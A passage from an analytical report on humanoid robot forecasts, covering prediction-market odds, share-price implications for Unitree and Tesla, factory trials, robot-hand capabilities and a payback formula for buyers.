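| 50,000 | 77% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 8% |
| 200,000 | 66% | 23% |
| 500,000 | 43% | 23% |
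| 1 million | 20% | 5% |
| 2 million | 15% | 15% (two million or more) |

The remaining 23% is the chance of fewer than 50,000. The median is where the chance falls to 50%, at roughly 400,000 robots.

Thin trading also left flaws in the ladder. Traders gave reaching 10,000 robots a 91% chance but reaching 5,000 only 88%, which is impossible because makers must build 5,000 before they build 10,000. They also thought a total above two million was three times as likely as one between one and two million. Anyone could have profited from the first mistake, but only in play money and after waiting up to two and a half years.

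A median of 400,000 now looks much too high. With about 70,000 robots shipped by the end of 2026, makers would have to ship another 330,000 in 2027, six times as many as in 2026. Manifold's stricter definition makes that total even harder to reach.

Traders seem to have been too cautious about the lowest thresholds. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will 10K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* stood at only 88%, although even the lowest of the main counts for that year was 13,000 robots shipped. Some traders may have doubted that enough of those robots had legs and usable hands. One had also warned that production figures would be hard to find because most makers were not publicly traded.

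Manifold has the same questions with later deadlines. Its *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2029?* rose from 60% in September 2024 to 78% by July 2025. *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* stood at 76% in December 2025, with 19 traders. An early commenter had called that question "an easy NO" and expected makers to build fewer than 2,500 a year until the end of the decade, but they shipped at least five times that many in 2025.

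These prices imply roughly even odds of a million humanoids by the end of 2030. Traders put the chance at 20% by the end of 2027 and 76% by the end of 2032. If the chance rises evenly in between, it reaches about 54% by the end of 2030. The 20% was surely too high, since reaching a million by then would require more than 900,000 robots in 2027, but replacing it with zero only lowers the 2030 estimate to 46%.

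For the total to rise from 70,000 at the end of 2026 to one million, shipments must grow by about 70% a year, reaching some 430,000 in 2030. SAG forecasts the same growth rate. The number would be higher under the trackers' broader definitions, because Manifold excludes wheeled robots and those without hands. The estimate is based on a few dozen small bets from 2025, so its agreement with the research firms' forecasts only weakly supports them.

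## What the share prices of Unitree and Tesla imply

Share prices are a vague guide to future robot sales, even though people who buy shares in robot makers risk far more money than traders on prediction markets do. Investors pay for future profits, and converting those into a number of robots requires several assumptions. Unitree's value in early December 2026 implies that it will sell about 160,000 humanoids in 2030 on one plausible set of assumptions, and about a million on another. Tesla's value is an even vaguer guide, because analysts disagree about how much of it comes from robots.

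### From a company's value to a number of robots

If a company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, its investors earn a return only when its total value rises. To give them a return of r a year for n years, the value must grow from V to V(1 + r)^n. Buyers at that point will pay some multiple M of the company's yearly profit, so the profit must by then be V(1 + r)^n / M. Dividing that by the profit on one robot gives N, the number of robots the company must sell in that year:

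N = V(1 + r)^n / (M × P × m)

- V is the company's value today, its share price times the number of shares.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors want for the risk they take.
- n is the number of years until the sales in question.
- M is the earnings multiple, the company's value in year n divided by its profit in that year.
- P is the average price of a robot.
- m is the net margin, the share of revenue left as profit after all costs.

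If investors in a company worth $10 billion want a return of 10% a year for four years, its value must reach $14.6 billion. At 30 times earnings, that requires an annual profit of $488 million. If the company sells robots for $20,000 each and keeps 20% of that as profit, it earns $4,000 per robot and must sell about 122,000 a year. If it keeps only 10%, it must sell twice as many.

### Unitree's finances

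Unitree sells almost nothing except robots, so the calculation is simpler than for Tesla. Its revenue in 2025 was 1.699 billion yuan (about $250 million), including 868 million from humanoids, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Few young robot makers are profitable, but Unitree made 590 million yuan excluding one-off items, a net margin of about 35%. Its gross margin, which deducts only the direct cost of the products, was about 60%.

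Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). The average fell to about 140,000 yuan for the roughly 1,950 robots sold in the fourth quarter. That estimate uses the nine-month humanoid revenue of 595 million yuan reported in Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

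The average price of Unitree's humanoids has probably fallen much further since. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1.817 billion yuan, only 7% more than in all of 2025. But by the trackers' figures, it shipped between 9,000 and 11,000 humanoids in those months, up from the roughly 5,500 it reported for all of 2025. If humanoids still accounted for 52% of revenue, their average price was between about 86,000 and 105,000 yuan.

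In the third quarter, Unitree's revenue rose by almost 70% from a year earlier but its net profit fell by 17%, so its net margin more than halved. 胡 attributes this to higher spending and a lower gross margin, which fell from 58.4% in the first quarter to 50.6% in the third. Research spending rose to 19% of revenue as Unitree paid for AI models, computing power and engineers. Over the first nine months of the year, research and sales costs grew by 327 million yuan, while gross profit grew by only 284 million.

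### The share listing of August 2026

Unitree raised 6.1 billion yuan by selling 40.45 million new shares, 10% of the enlarged company, at 150.80 yuan each, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That price valued the whole company at about 61 billion yuan, or $9 billion. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026) reports that the price was 219 times the previous year's earnings. The multiple drops to about 103 if earnings exclude one-off items, mainly the cost of shares given to staff.

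Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai on 19 August at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the issue price. By 27 August they had fallen 44% to 615 yuan, and analysts blamed both the rise and the fall on the small number of shares on the market, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Investors could trade only 7.4% of the company, worth about 18 billion yuan at that day's price, but those trades set the value of the whole company at 249 billion yuan.

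Unitree's shares reached a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October (Zhang, 2026, *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan*). They then doubled in less than seven weeks, to 818.25 yuan on the afternoon of 30 November (东方财富网, 2026, *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落*). Later that day, China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced export controls on certain items related to legged robots. By midday on 1 December the shares were down almost 8% at 747.12 yuan, a fall that *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？* (林, 2026) links to the announcement.

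At that price Unitree is worth about 302 billion yuan, or $45 billion. This is about 130 times its revenue over the latest twelve months and nearly 600 times its profit excluding one-off items.

### Two answers from one share price

The table shows how many humanoids Unitree must sell in 2030 to justify a market value of 302 billion yuan, assuming for now that it sells nothing else.

| | High-margin case | Low-margin case |
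|---|---|---|
| Return investors want (r) | 8% | 12% |
| Years (n) | 4 | 4 |
| Earnings multiple in 2030 (M) | 50 | 30 |
| Average price (P) | 168,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Net margin (m) | 30% | 15% |
| Profit needed in 2030 | 8.2 billion yuan | 15.9 billion yuan |
| Humanoids sold in 2030 | about 163,000 | about 1.06 million |

The high-margin case resembles Unitree in 2025. It requires the average price to recover, which could happen if, as Morgan Stanley expects, customers move from small robots to full-size ones. The low-margin case is closer to the company's recent results. The price in that case is about what Unitree now seems to get for an average humanoid, and the new G1+ sells for 95,000 yuan including tax (董 and 任, 2026, *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元*). The 15% net margin in this case is below the 19% that Unitree earned in the first nine months of 2026, but Unitree's margin was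 falling and more competitors are entering the market.

The two answers differ by a factor of 6.5. The net margin accounts for a factor of two, and the average price and the earnings multiple each account for a factor of about 1.7. The return that investors want accounts for much less.

Unitree is likely to ship about 15,000 humanoids in 2026, by Counterpoint's count. To reach 163,000 by 2030, its shipments would have to grow about 80% a year, close to what Deutsche Bank and IDC expect for the whole market. If Unitree then held 25% of the market, about its share in the third quarter of 2026, world shipments would be about 650,000.

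In the low-margin case, Unitree's shipments would have to nearly triple every year for four years. The company would then sell almost as many robots as Bank of America expects from all makers combined, and its revenue of about $16 billion would exceed Morgan Stanley's $15 billion forecast for the entire Chinese market. Few analysts would forecast numbers that high for 2030. If margins stay low, the share price makes sense only if investors expect most of the profit to come much later, or from something other than humanoids.

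#### Four-legged robots

Humanoids brought in 51.78% of Unitree's revenue in 2025 and four-legged robots 41.62% (张, 2026, *市值3000亿后，宇树机器人何时能够更聪明？*). If humanoids provide the same share of profit in 2030, the company needs to sell only about 85,000 of them in the high-margin case and 550,000 in the low-margin case.

At 2025 prices, Unitree has to sell about six four-legged robots to replace the revenue from one humanoid. It sold 17,946 four-legged robots in the first three quarters of that year, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, and their share of revenue implies an average price of about 27,000 yuan. If the market for four-legged robots becomes saturated before 2030, humanoids would have to provide more of the profit and the estimates would go back up.

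Unitree may also earn money from software. Hardware still provides nearly 99% of its revenue, Caixin Global reports, but the company plans to spend more than two billion yuan from its share sale on AI models for robots. If it could license those models to other makers, it would profit from them without shipping robots of its own.

#### Profits after 2030

A buyer who pays 50 times earnings in 2030 is paying mostly for later growth, so the high-margin case already assumes a large market in the 2030s. Repeating the calculation for 2035, with n set to 9 and the multiple lowered to 30 because growth will probably have slowed by then, gives the result that Unitree would have to sell about 400,000 humanoids that year. If its sales grew at a constant rate from 15,000 in 2026 to that total, it would sell only about 65,000 in 2030.

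If other products still provide 48% of the profit, the figure for 2030 falls to about 48,000. The share price is therefore consistent with about 50,000 to a million Unitree humanoids that year. If Unitree has a quarter of the market, that means between 200,000 and four million robots worldwide, a range that includes nearly all the banks' forecasts and most of the research firms'. Investors expect Unitree to become much larger, but its share price gives little indication of when.

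### How much of Tesla is Optimus?

Tesla earns most of its money from cars and energy storage, and much of its value depends on robotaxis and self-driving software. V in the formula has to be only the part of Tesla's value that comes from Optimus, which nobody can observe directly.

Analysts estimate how much Optimus contributes to Tesla's value by valuing each business separately and adding up the results. Andrew Percoco, who took over Morgan Stanley's coverage of Tesla in December 2025, set a price target of $425 a share. He assigned $145 of it to software and other services, $125 to robotaxis, $60 to Optimus, $55 to making cars and $40 to energy. Optimus was 14% of his total, or roughly $200 billion across all shares.

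In 2024, the investment firm ARK Invest, one of Tesla's most optimistic shareholders, expected robotaxis to account for nearly 90% of the company's value in 2029, leaving little for any other business. Musk, by contrast, wrote in September 2025 that about 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from Optimus.

Under the assumptions used for Unitree, converted to dollars, each $100 billion of value assigned to Optimus implies sales of about 360,000 robots in 2030 in the high-margin case and 2.3 million in the low-margin case. Percoco's $200 billion valuation of Optimus would require sales of between 730,000 and 4.7 million. If Optimus made up 80% of Tesla's value, which is Musk's figure, at the same $425 share price, Tesla would need to sell about four million of the robots in 2030 even in the high-margin case. That is more than three times Bank of America's forecast for all humanoid robots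 worldwide.

An analyst can value Optimus at $200 billion without expecting sales on that scale by 2030, because most of the profit may come in the late 2030s or the 2040s. A large valuation can also combine a small chance of enormous sales with a large chance of almost none. The formula reduces these possibilities to a single number of robots, which may be one that nobody considers likely.

#### The million-robot milestone

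In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk shares in twelve instalments over ten years. To earn each instalment, Musk must raise the company's market value to a set level, ranging from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet an operating target. The operating targets include delivering a million robots, delivering 20 million vehicles and having a million robotaxis in commercial use.

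The million robots are a cumulative total, not a yearly rate, and they need not be humanoid. If Tesla built 10,000 in 2026 and raised output by 50% a year, it would pass a million during 2035 while building only about 50,000 in 2030. The award therefore gives Musk a reason to build many robots by the mid-2030s, but it is weak evidence of how many Tesla will ship in 2030.

### Tesla's targets and what it built

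Tesla's record of delays is a reason to discount its plans. In April 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla might sell Optimus to outside customers by the end of 2025. A few months later he said he hoped for large-scale production for other companies in 2026. In January 2026 he gave the end of 2027 as the date for sales to the public, two years later than the date he gave in April 2024.

| Year | Tesla's target | What it built |
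|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 10,000 robots, reduced to 5,000 in March | a few hundred (Omdia) to nearly 800 (Counterpoint) |
| 2026 | 50,000 robots, according to Musk in March 2025 | a few dozen a week in the second quarter, several hundred a week in August |
| End of 2026 | more than 1,000 a week | – |
| End of 2027 | sales to the public | – |
| Later | about 20,000 a week in Fremont and 10 million a year in Texas | – |

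Even on Counterpoint's higher estimate, Tesla built less than a sixth of its reduced target for 2025. Fortune gives Omdia's lower one.

Optimus output rose sharply in 2026. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in early May and converted their production line in Fremont, California, to Optimus. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report by the technology publication The Information that gives the weekly figures for 2026 and the managers' goals for Fremont. Tesla would build about 7,000 robots in 2026 if output stayed at a few hundred a week after August, and could build about 15,000 if output rose steadily to 1,000 a week by the end of December. Either total would be a tenfold increase or close to it, but still far below 50,000.

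A rate of 1,000 a week would give Tesla 52,000 robots in 2027, about a year later than Musk had planned. The eventual goal of 20,000 a week, or roughly a million a year, is 20 times higher. Suppliers were already struggling to maintain quality at a few hundred robots a week, and the robots' hands broke easily.

Tesla has become more careful about publishing numbers. In its quarterly update of 21 October, it described Fremont as an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). On the accompanying call, Musk said that robots for customers could be ready in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Before public sales can begin, Tesla still has to design and test a more durable robot than the one it is building now.

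The Texas factory is further from production. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by September builders had put up most of its steel frame and begun pouring concrete floors. Its planned capacity of 10 million robots a year is more than eight times Bank of America's forecast for world shipments in 2030. Tesla can install production lines in stages as demand grows, so even a finished building would be weak evidence that the company will make millions of robots.

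Tesla keeps most of the robots it has built so far for testing, training and data collection, and whether trackers count them now matters for the world total. Counterpoint's market shares for the third quarter of 2026 leave about 4,000 robots for all makers outside the top three, including Tesla. Tesla could have built about 3,000 in August and September alone, so Counterpoint probably left out many of them. If Tesla builds 50,000 robots for its own use in 2027, a tracker that counts them could report almost twice the growth of one that doesn't.

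### Other makers' capacity

Several other companies have announced how many robots they will be able to make.

| Maker | Yearly capacity target | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics | more than 10,000 at its factory in Oregon | 2023 |
| Figure AI | up to 12,000 on its first line | 2025 |
| UBTECH | 5,000 in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027 | 2025 |
| Hyundai, owner of Boston Dynamics | 30,000 by 2028 | 2025 |

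These targets are poor forecasts of sales. Agility announced its factory in 2023, but by IDC's count it shipped fewer than 100 robots in 2025, less than 1% of the factory's planned capacity. UBTECH, by contrast, shipped roughly 3,200 robots in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost 13,000. That is already above its target for 2027, although the target may cover only its industrial models.

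The four targets total about 62,000 robots a year, hardly more than the world is likely to ship in 2026. Only Tesla has announced plans on the scale of a million a year or more, so the highest forecasts for 2030 will come true only if Tesla succeeds or other makers expand far beyond these targets. Chinese makers can probably expand quickly if orders arrive, but Fortune reports that some experts already see demand lagging behind capacity.

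### Do the prices only measure enthusiasm?

Critics of these valuations argue that investors are buying out of excitement about robots, without a considered view of sales in 2030. Unitree's first months on the stock market support this argument. The table applies the same two sets of assumptions to Unitree's market value on four dates.

| | Share price (yuan) | Company value (billion yuan) | 2030 sales, high-margin case | 2030 sales, low-margin case |
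|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue price | 150.80 | 61 | 33,000 | 213,000 |
| Opening price, 19 August | 1,100 | 445 | 240,000 | 1.6 million |
| Low, 15 October | 404.03 | 163 | 88,000 | 570,000 |
| Midday, 1 December | 747.12 | 302 | 163,000 | 1.06 million |

No news about robots between August and October would justify cutting a forecast for 2030 by almost two-thirds. The rebound is just as hard to explain, because it continued after Unitree reported lower profits. On 23 November the shares rose by 20%, the exchange's daily limit. According to *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026), that followed a government plan to promote robots in elderly care, but also measures to stop a general fall in Chinese shares.

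Buyers were paying far above the issue price for new Chinese shares in several industries at the time, so much of Unitree's first-day jump had nothing to do with robots. 董 and 任 compared Unitree with 14 other companies that listed in China in August 2026. Two of them, including a laser company, rose more than Unitree on their first day, and by the twentieth day of trading all 15 had fallen from their first-day closing prices.

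The issue price may therefore be the best guide to what professional investors thought Unitree was worth, since they submitted bids before the listing and the highest bids did not count. Under the high-margin assumptions, this price implies that Unitree will ship 33,000 humanoids in 2030, only about twice as many as it is likely to ship in 2026. But Chinese companies often sell new shares for less than buyers would pay, so the issue price is probably too low.

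The Solactive China Humanoid Robotics Index, which follows 20 listed Chinese robot makers and parts suppliers, has a longer record. It peaked in September 2025, according to 龙, although The Star's *China’s robotics stocks face investor scrutiny* (2025), a Bloomberg report, dates the peak to October. By the start of December 2025 the index had fallen almost 20%, and at the end of August 2026 it was still below its peak. Meanwhile, shipments rose from about 16,000 in all of 2025 to more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count.

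This mismatch shows that share prices are a poor measure of current shipments, but investors may still have been rational. They may have expected even faster growth. In late 2025, according to Morgan Stanley, optimists expected more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, almost twice the likely total. Investors may also have concluded that competition would reduce the profit on each robot, which in the formula lowers a company's value even if it sells just as many. Unitree's third-quarter results, with higher sales and lower profits, fit this explanation.

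Share prices in late 2025 were hard to justify, even after falling almost 20%. The index traded at about 58 times the profits that analysts expected for the following year, compared with 32 for an index of large Chinese technology companies. UBTECH's shares had more than doubled in 2025 despite a loss of 414 million yuan in the first half. Shares in Ningbo Zhongda Leader, a gearbox maker, had risen 186% even though its latest quarterly profit was down 19%.

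Enthusiasm can still affect how many robots get built, because it makes money easier to raise. Unitree had planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan and received 6.1 billion, more than three times its revenue in 2025. It sold those shares at the issue price, so the later surge in price enriched shareholders but gave the company no more to spend. Private investors kept funding the industry after Unitree's shares fell in August. That month, the carmaker XPeng's humanoid business signed agreements to raise $900 million, Caixin Global reports. Chinese regulators are reportedly growing more cautious about letting other humanoid makers list, according to Outlook Business. If they block those listings, smaller makers could run short of money before they earn any from their robots.

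## Whether the robots do useful work, and when they pay for themselves

A few humanoid robots already do productive work. In the best-documented factory trials, a handful of robots repeat one or a few simple tasks, usually more slowly than a person but sometimes with almost no errors. Whether this performance is good enough to sell robots depends heavily on wages. Under the assumptions below, a $40,000 robot that works as fast as a person pays for itself in about five months at an American wage and about two years at a Chinese one. At half that speed, it takes 11 months in the United States and almost eight years in China, which is longer than the robot is likely to last.

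### Figure at BMW

The American start-up Figure AI ran one of the longest trials, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its robots took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the humanoids ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The trial used only two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025).

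Those totals give a rough estimate of the robots' speed. The robots had to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages 150 seconds per cycle, or about 56% of the required pace. They may have been faster when the line was moving, because the 1,250 hours could include time spent waiting for it.

Figure aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human help during a shift. It published these targets but not the results. It disclosed that the forearm failed more often than any other component, because the design packs wrist joints, cables and electronics into a small space that easily overheats. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03.

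A worker keeping to the 84-second cycle would have needed 700 hours for the same 30,000 cycles. At $30 an hour, that is $21,000 of labour, a poor return on two robots and nearly a year of engineering, so the trial makes more sense as research. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that BMW has since moved on to Figure 03 and a different job, arranging parts in the order the assembly line needs them. In August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

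### AgiBot at Longcheer

AgiBot published much more detail about its trial at Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang. For six days in June 2026, it livestreamed its robots working on a tablet production line. The Shanghai government reports that eight robots loaded, unloaded and moved tablets. AgiBot (2026) counted 64,828 tasks in a little over 64 hours, with a success rate of 99.99%, or about six failures. The line produced 17,625 products in that time, about 275 an hour.

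If all eight robots worked throughout, each completed about 127 tasks an hour, or one every 28 seconds. AgiBot had said in April that a single operation took 18 to 20 seconds, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). The robots may therefore have spent about a third of their time waiting for the next tablet.

The livestream makes the result more credible than an edited video would, although AgiBot still chose the task and did the counting. AgiBot did not publish how fast a worker does the same job, so the trial is good evidence of reliability but poor evidence of productivity. Longcheer said in AgiBot's April announcement that setting up the robots on the line had taken four months. Leikeji reports that Longcheer had four robots running stably at one point and planned to have 100 in the third quarter and eventually nearly 1,000.

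In one other trial, a robot was faster than a person. The G2, the model used at Longcheer, tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), which calls the maker PIABOT. At its fastest, the robot would make about 40% more parts an hour. However, the task is short and always the same, which suits almost any machine.

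### Car parts, clothing and parcels

Xiaomi uses its own humanoids to sort parts in its electric car factory. They completed an eight-hour shift, and their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). At 98%, a robot that handled 100 parts an hour would still make two mistakes an hour, compared with one every 100 hours at the rate AgiBot reported. Somebody has to stay nearby unless the robot detects and corrects its own mistakes.

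Clothing is harder because fabric is soft and slippery. The Chinese sewing technology company Aitu is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for sewing machines. Aitu reports a 97% success rate at separating the pieces, but only for one product and one type of fabric. In June its chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, put the robot's efficiency at 20 to 30% of a worker's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). The robot also needs a different hand for each step. Even so, the sewing equipment maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000 humanoids to work in clothing factories. That is about half as many as all factories and warehouses took in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's figures.

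Published results probably make trials look more successful than they usually are, because companies have little reason to publicise trials in which the robots keep breaking down. When a reporter from 潮新闻 went to see humanoids at a Zeekr car factory, the robots were back at the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers repeatedly declined visits, most often giving the same explanation.

The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years and to pay for them as a service, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan depends on successful trials, and even if carried out in full, it averages only 250 robots a year. For forecasts of several hundred thousand working robots in 2030 to come true, there would have to be more than a thousand customers like GXO.

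### What robot hands can do

The trials above mostly involve picking up an object and putting it down in the right place. Robots are much less reliable at tasks that need fingers. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* reported success rates of 32 to 92% on dexterous tasks for an Apollo 2 robot controlled by Gemini Robotics 2, Google's newest AI model for robots, which Google DeepMind had announced two weeks earlier (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the results from the company's charts.

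| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands, moving its whole body | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
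| Franka Duo, two fixed arms with a two-fingered gripper | Inserting parts precisely | 89.6% |
| | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |

The 92% is an exception, since the five-fingered hand failed more often than it succeeded at the other four tasks. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* points out that unscrewing a bulb leaves room for error, but screwing one in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned while it turns. The gripper did better, but on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Parada also acknowledges that the robots need to move faster.

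Longer jobs fail more often because every step can go wrong. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the robot cannot recover from a failure, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes only 59% of five-step jobs. To finish 99% of them, it must succeed at about 99.8% of steps. Google's planning model can detect a failed step and try again, which helps when the robot drops a spoon but can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

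Robots are improving quickly at household tasks but still have far to go. In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robots completed 56% of attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, compared with 9% for a version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

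Progress in general-purpose AI does not automatically make robots better at handling objects. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot with dexterous hands and asked it to pick up a toy. The model failed all three one-hour attempts when it used grasping code it had written itself. With a script written by a person, it succeeded all three times but took between 9 and 26 minutes. One reason for such slowness is the time a large model takes to work out its next move.

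### The shortage of data on touch

Robots learn to handle objects from recordings, and very few recordings include touch. A video shows where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press. Operators who control robot hands remotely usually cannot feel the object. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) explains that controlling 20 joints this way is slow. Touch sensors also differ between hands, which makes it hard to reuse one hand's recordings to train another.

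Research datasets are small as a result. *HRDexDB* (2026) contains 3,215 attempts to grasp an object, 541 of them by people. Even experienced operators struggled to reproduce some pinch grips because one robot hand's thumb could not move far enough. Hands also need more data than simple arms do. The humanoids in *RoboTacDex* (2026), a dataset that combines vision and touch, have up to 26 independent movements to learn.

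Companies are trying to solve this by recording people instead of robots. Workers wear sensor gloves, frames whose joints match those of a robot hand, or cameras that film their hands at work. Pei cites press reports of companies with 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours of these recordings. In one experiment in the survey, 10,000 hours of glove data trained a robot better than two million hours of web video. In another, a robot trained on five parts human data to one part robot data did worse than one trained on a two-to-one mix. If that result holds generally, companies will keep buying robots for data collection even as gloves become common.

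Adapting a trained model to a new robot takes far less data. Parada reports that the smaller, onboard version of Gemini Robotics 2 can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. But Google DeepMind (2026) evaluated that model mainly on two-armed tasks done while standing, so humanoids that walk around may need more data.

Hands are becoming cheaper. Pei reports that a hand with 22 independent movements now costs about $6,500, while older research hands cost more than $100,000. A pair would still cost about $13,000, roughly four times what Bank of America estimates both hands will cost in 2030. Pei also cites a Xiaomi study of 1,827 factory procedures, in which hands with 17 to 21 independent movements held objects securely 15 to 38% more often than simpler ones. A robot with cheap, simple hands will therefore be able to do fewer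 of the jobs forecasters have in mind.

### The payback formula

The payback period is the time a robot needs to save its buyer what it cost:

T = C / (H × s × w − U − S)

- T is the payback period in years.
- C is the cost of the robot, including installation.
- H is the number of hours it works in a year.
- s is its speed relative to a person, so 0.5 means half as fast.
- w is the hourly cost of a worker, including taxes and benefits.
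- U is the yearly cost of upkeep, such as repairs and new batteries.
- S is the yearly cost of the people who supervise the robot.

AgiBot has proposed a similar measure of output called the "Worken". It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own and by their output relative to a benchmark such as a person's (Koetsier, 2026, *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot*). Worken per robot per year therefore equals H × s in the formula.

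Suppose a robot costs $40,000, about the average price that Morgan Stanley's forecast implies for China in 2026. Each year it works 4,000 hours (two eight-hour shifts on 250 days) and needs $6,000 of upkeep. One person supervises ten robots. A worker costs $30 an hour in the United States and $7 in China. The hours, upkeep and wages are illustrative round numbers.

At full speed in the United States, the robot does $120,000 of work a year. After $6,000 for upkeep and $12,000 for supervision, $102,000 remains, so the robot pays for itself in 0.39 years. In China the same work is worth $28,000, and $19,200 remains after $6,000 for upkeep and $2,800 for supervision.

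| Speed relative to a worker | Yearly saving, US | Payback, US | Yearly saving, China | Payback, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $102,000 | 5 months | $19,200 | 2.1 years |
| 50% | $42,000 | 11 months | $5,200 | 7.7 years |
| 25% | $12,000 | 3.3 years | −$1,800 | never |

Halving a robot's speed more than doubles its payback period, because it does half as much work but costs just as much to maintain and supervise. The payback period grows more in China, where upkeep takes a larger share of the savings. Even the robot in the top row of the table is only half as efficient as the one in Goldman's 2024 model.

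Price cuts alone could make many slow robots worth buying in China, where a $20,000 robot with upkeep of $3,000 would pay for itself in 11 months at full speed and 2.4 years at half speed. If import rules keep new Chinese models out of the United States, buyers there may pay closer to the $150,000 that Morgan Stanley expects robots to cost in rich countries in 2028. With upkeep at the same 15% of the price, a $150,000 robot would take 1.8 years to pay for itself at full speed and almost six years at half speed.

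#### Supervision and upkeep

The example may be too generous about supervision. AgiBot began its large deployments with one employee per robot and has since reached one for every three, 胡 reports. One for every ten is its target for the end of 2026. If one person supervises k robots, the labour saved per robot is

(s − 1/k) × H × w

so with k = 3, a robot that works at a third of a person's speed saves nothing, even if the robot is free. At full speed in China, the $40,000 robot would then take 3.2 years to pay for itself, and at half speed it never would. AgiBot's president, Peng Zhihui, made the same point by saying that customers will not buy in volume while every robot needs a "nanny".

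The robots may also work fewer hours. AgiBot's largest total so far comes from 300 robots that perform at the Chimelong amusement parks. They started in late September and had produced 33,480 Worken by late October, or about 112 each. If the total covers the whole period, each robot did the equivalent of roughly three hours of human work a day, compared with 16 on each working day in the example.

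Replacing worn-out hands could raise the cost of upkeep. Pei mentions an open-source hand that completed 10,000 cycles without failing and a commercial one whose maker claims more than 300,000 grasps. At the pace of the Longcheer robots, with one grasp per task, a hand would reach 10,000 grasps in about 80 hours and 300,000 in about seven months of two-shift work. A factory that had to replace $13,000 of hands every seven months would spend over $20,000 a year on them, more than the whole saving at a Chinese wage.

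Aitu's estimate that its sewing robot could pay for itself in 18 months is hard to reconcile with the robot's speed. If the robot is 25% as efficient as a worker and replaces labor that costs $7 an hour, running it 24 hours a day, 300 days a year, would save $12,600 a year, or about $19,000 in 18 months. For the estimate to hold, the robot would have to cost less than that, even before upkeep and supervision, or have become much faster since June.

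By this formula, robots save the most money where wages are high, but Chinese customers receive most of the world's shipments. For labour savings to drive rapid growth in shipments by 2030, either Chinese makers must sell many more robots abroad, or robots must become cheap and fast enough to compete with Chinese workers.

### Brooks's case against humanoids

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is one of the best-known critics of humanoid robots. He has a commercial interest, since his current company, Robust AI, sells mobile robots for warehouses, but he also has long experience of deploying robots in real buildings.

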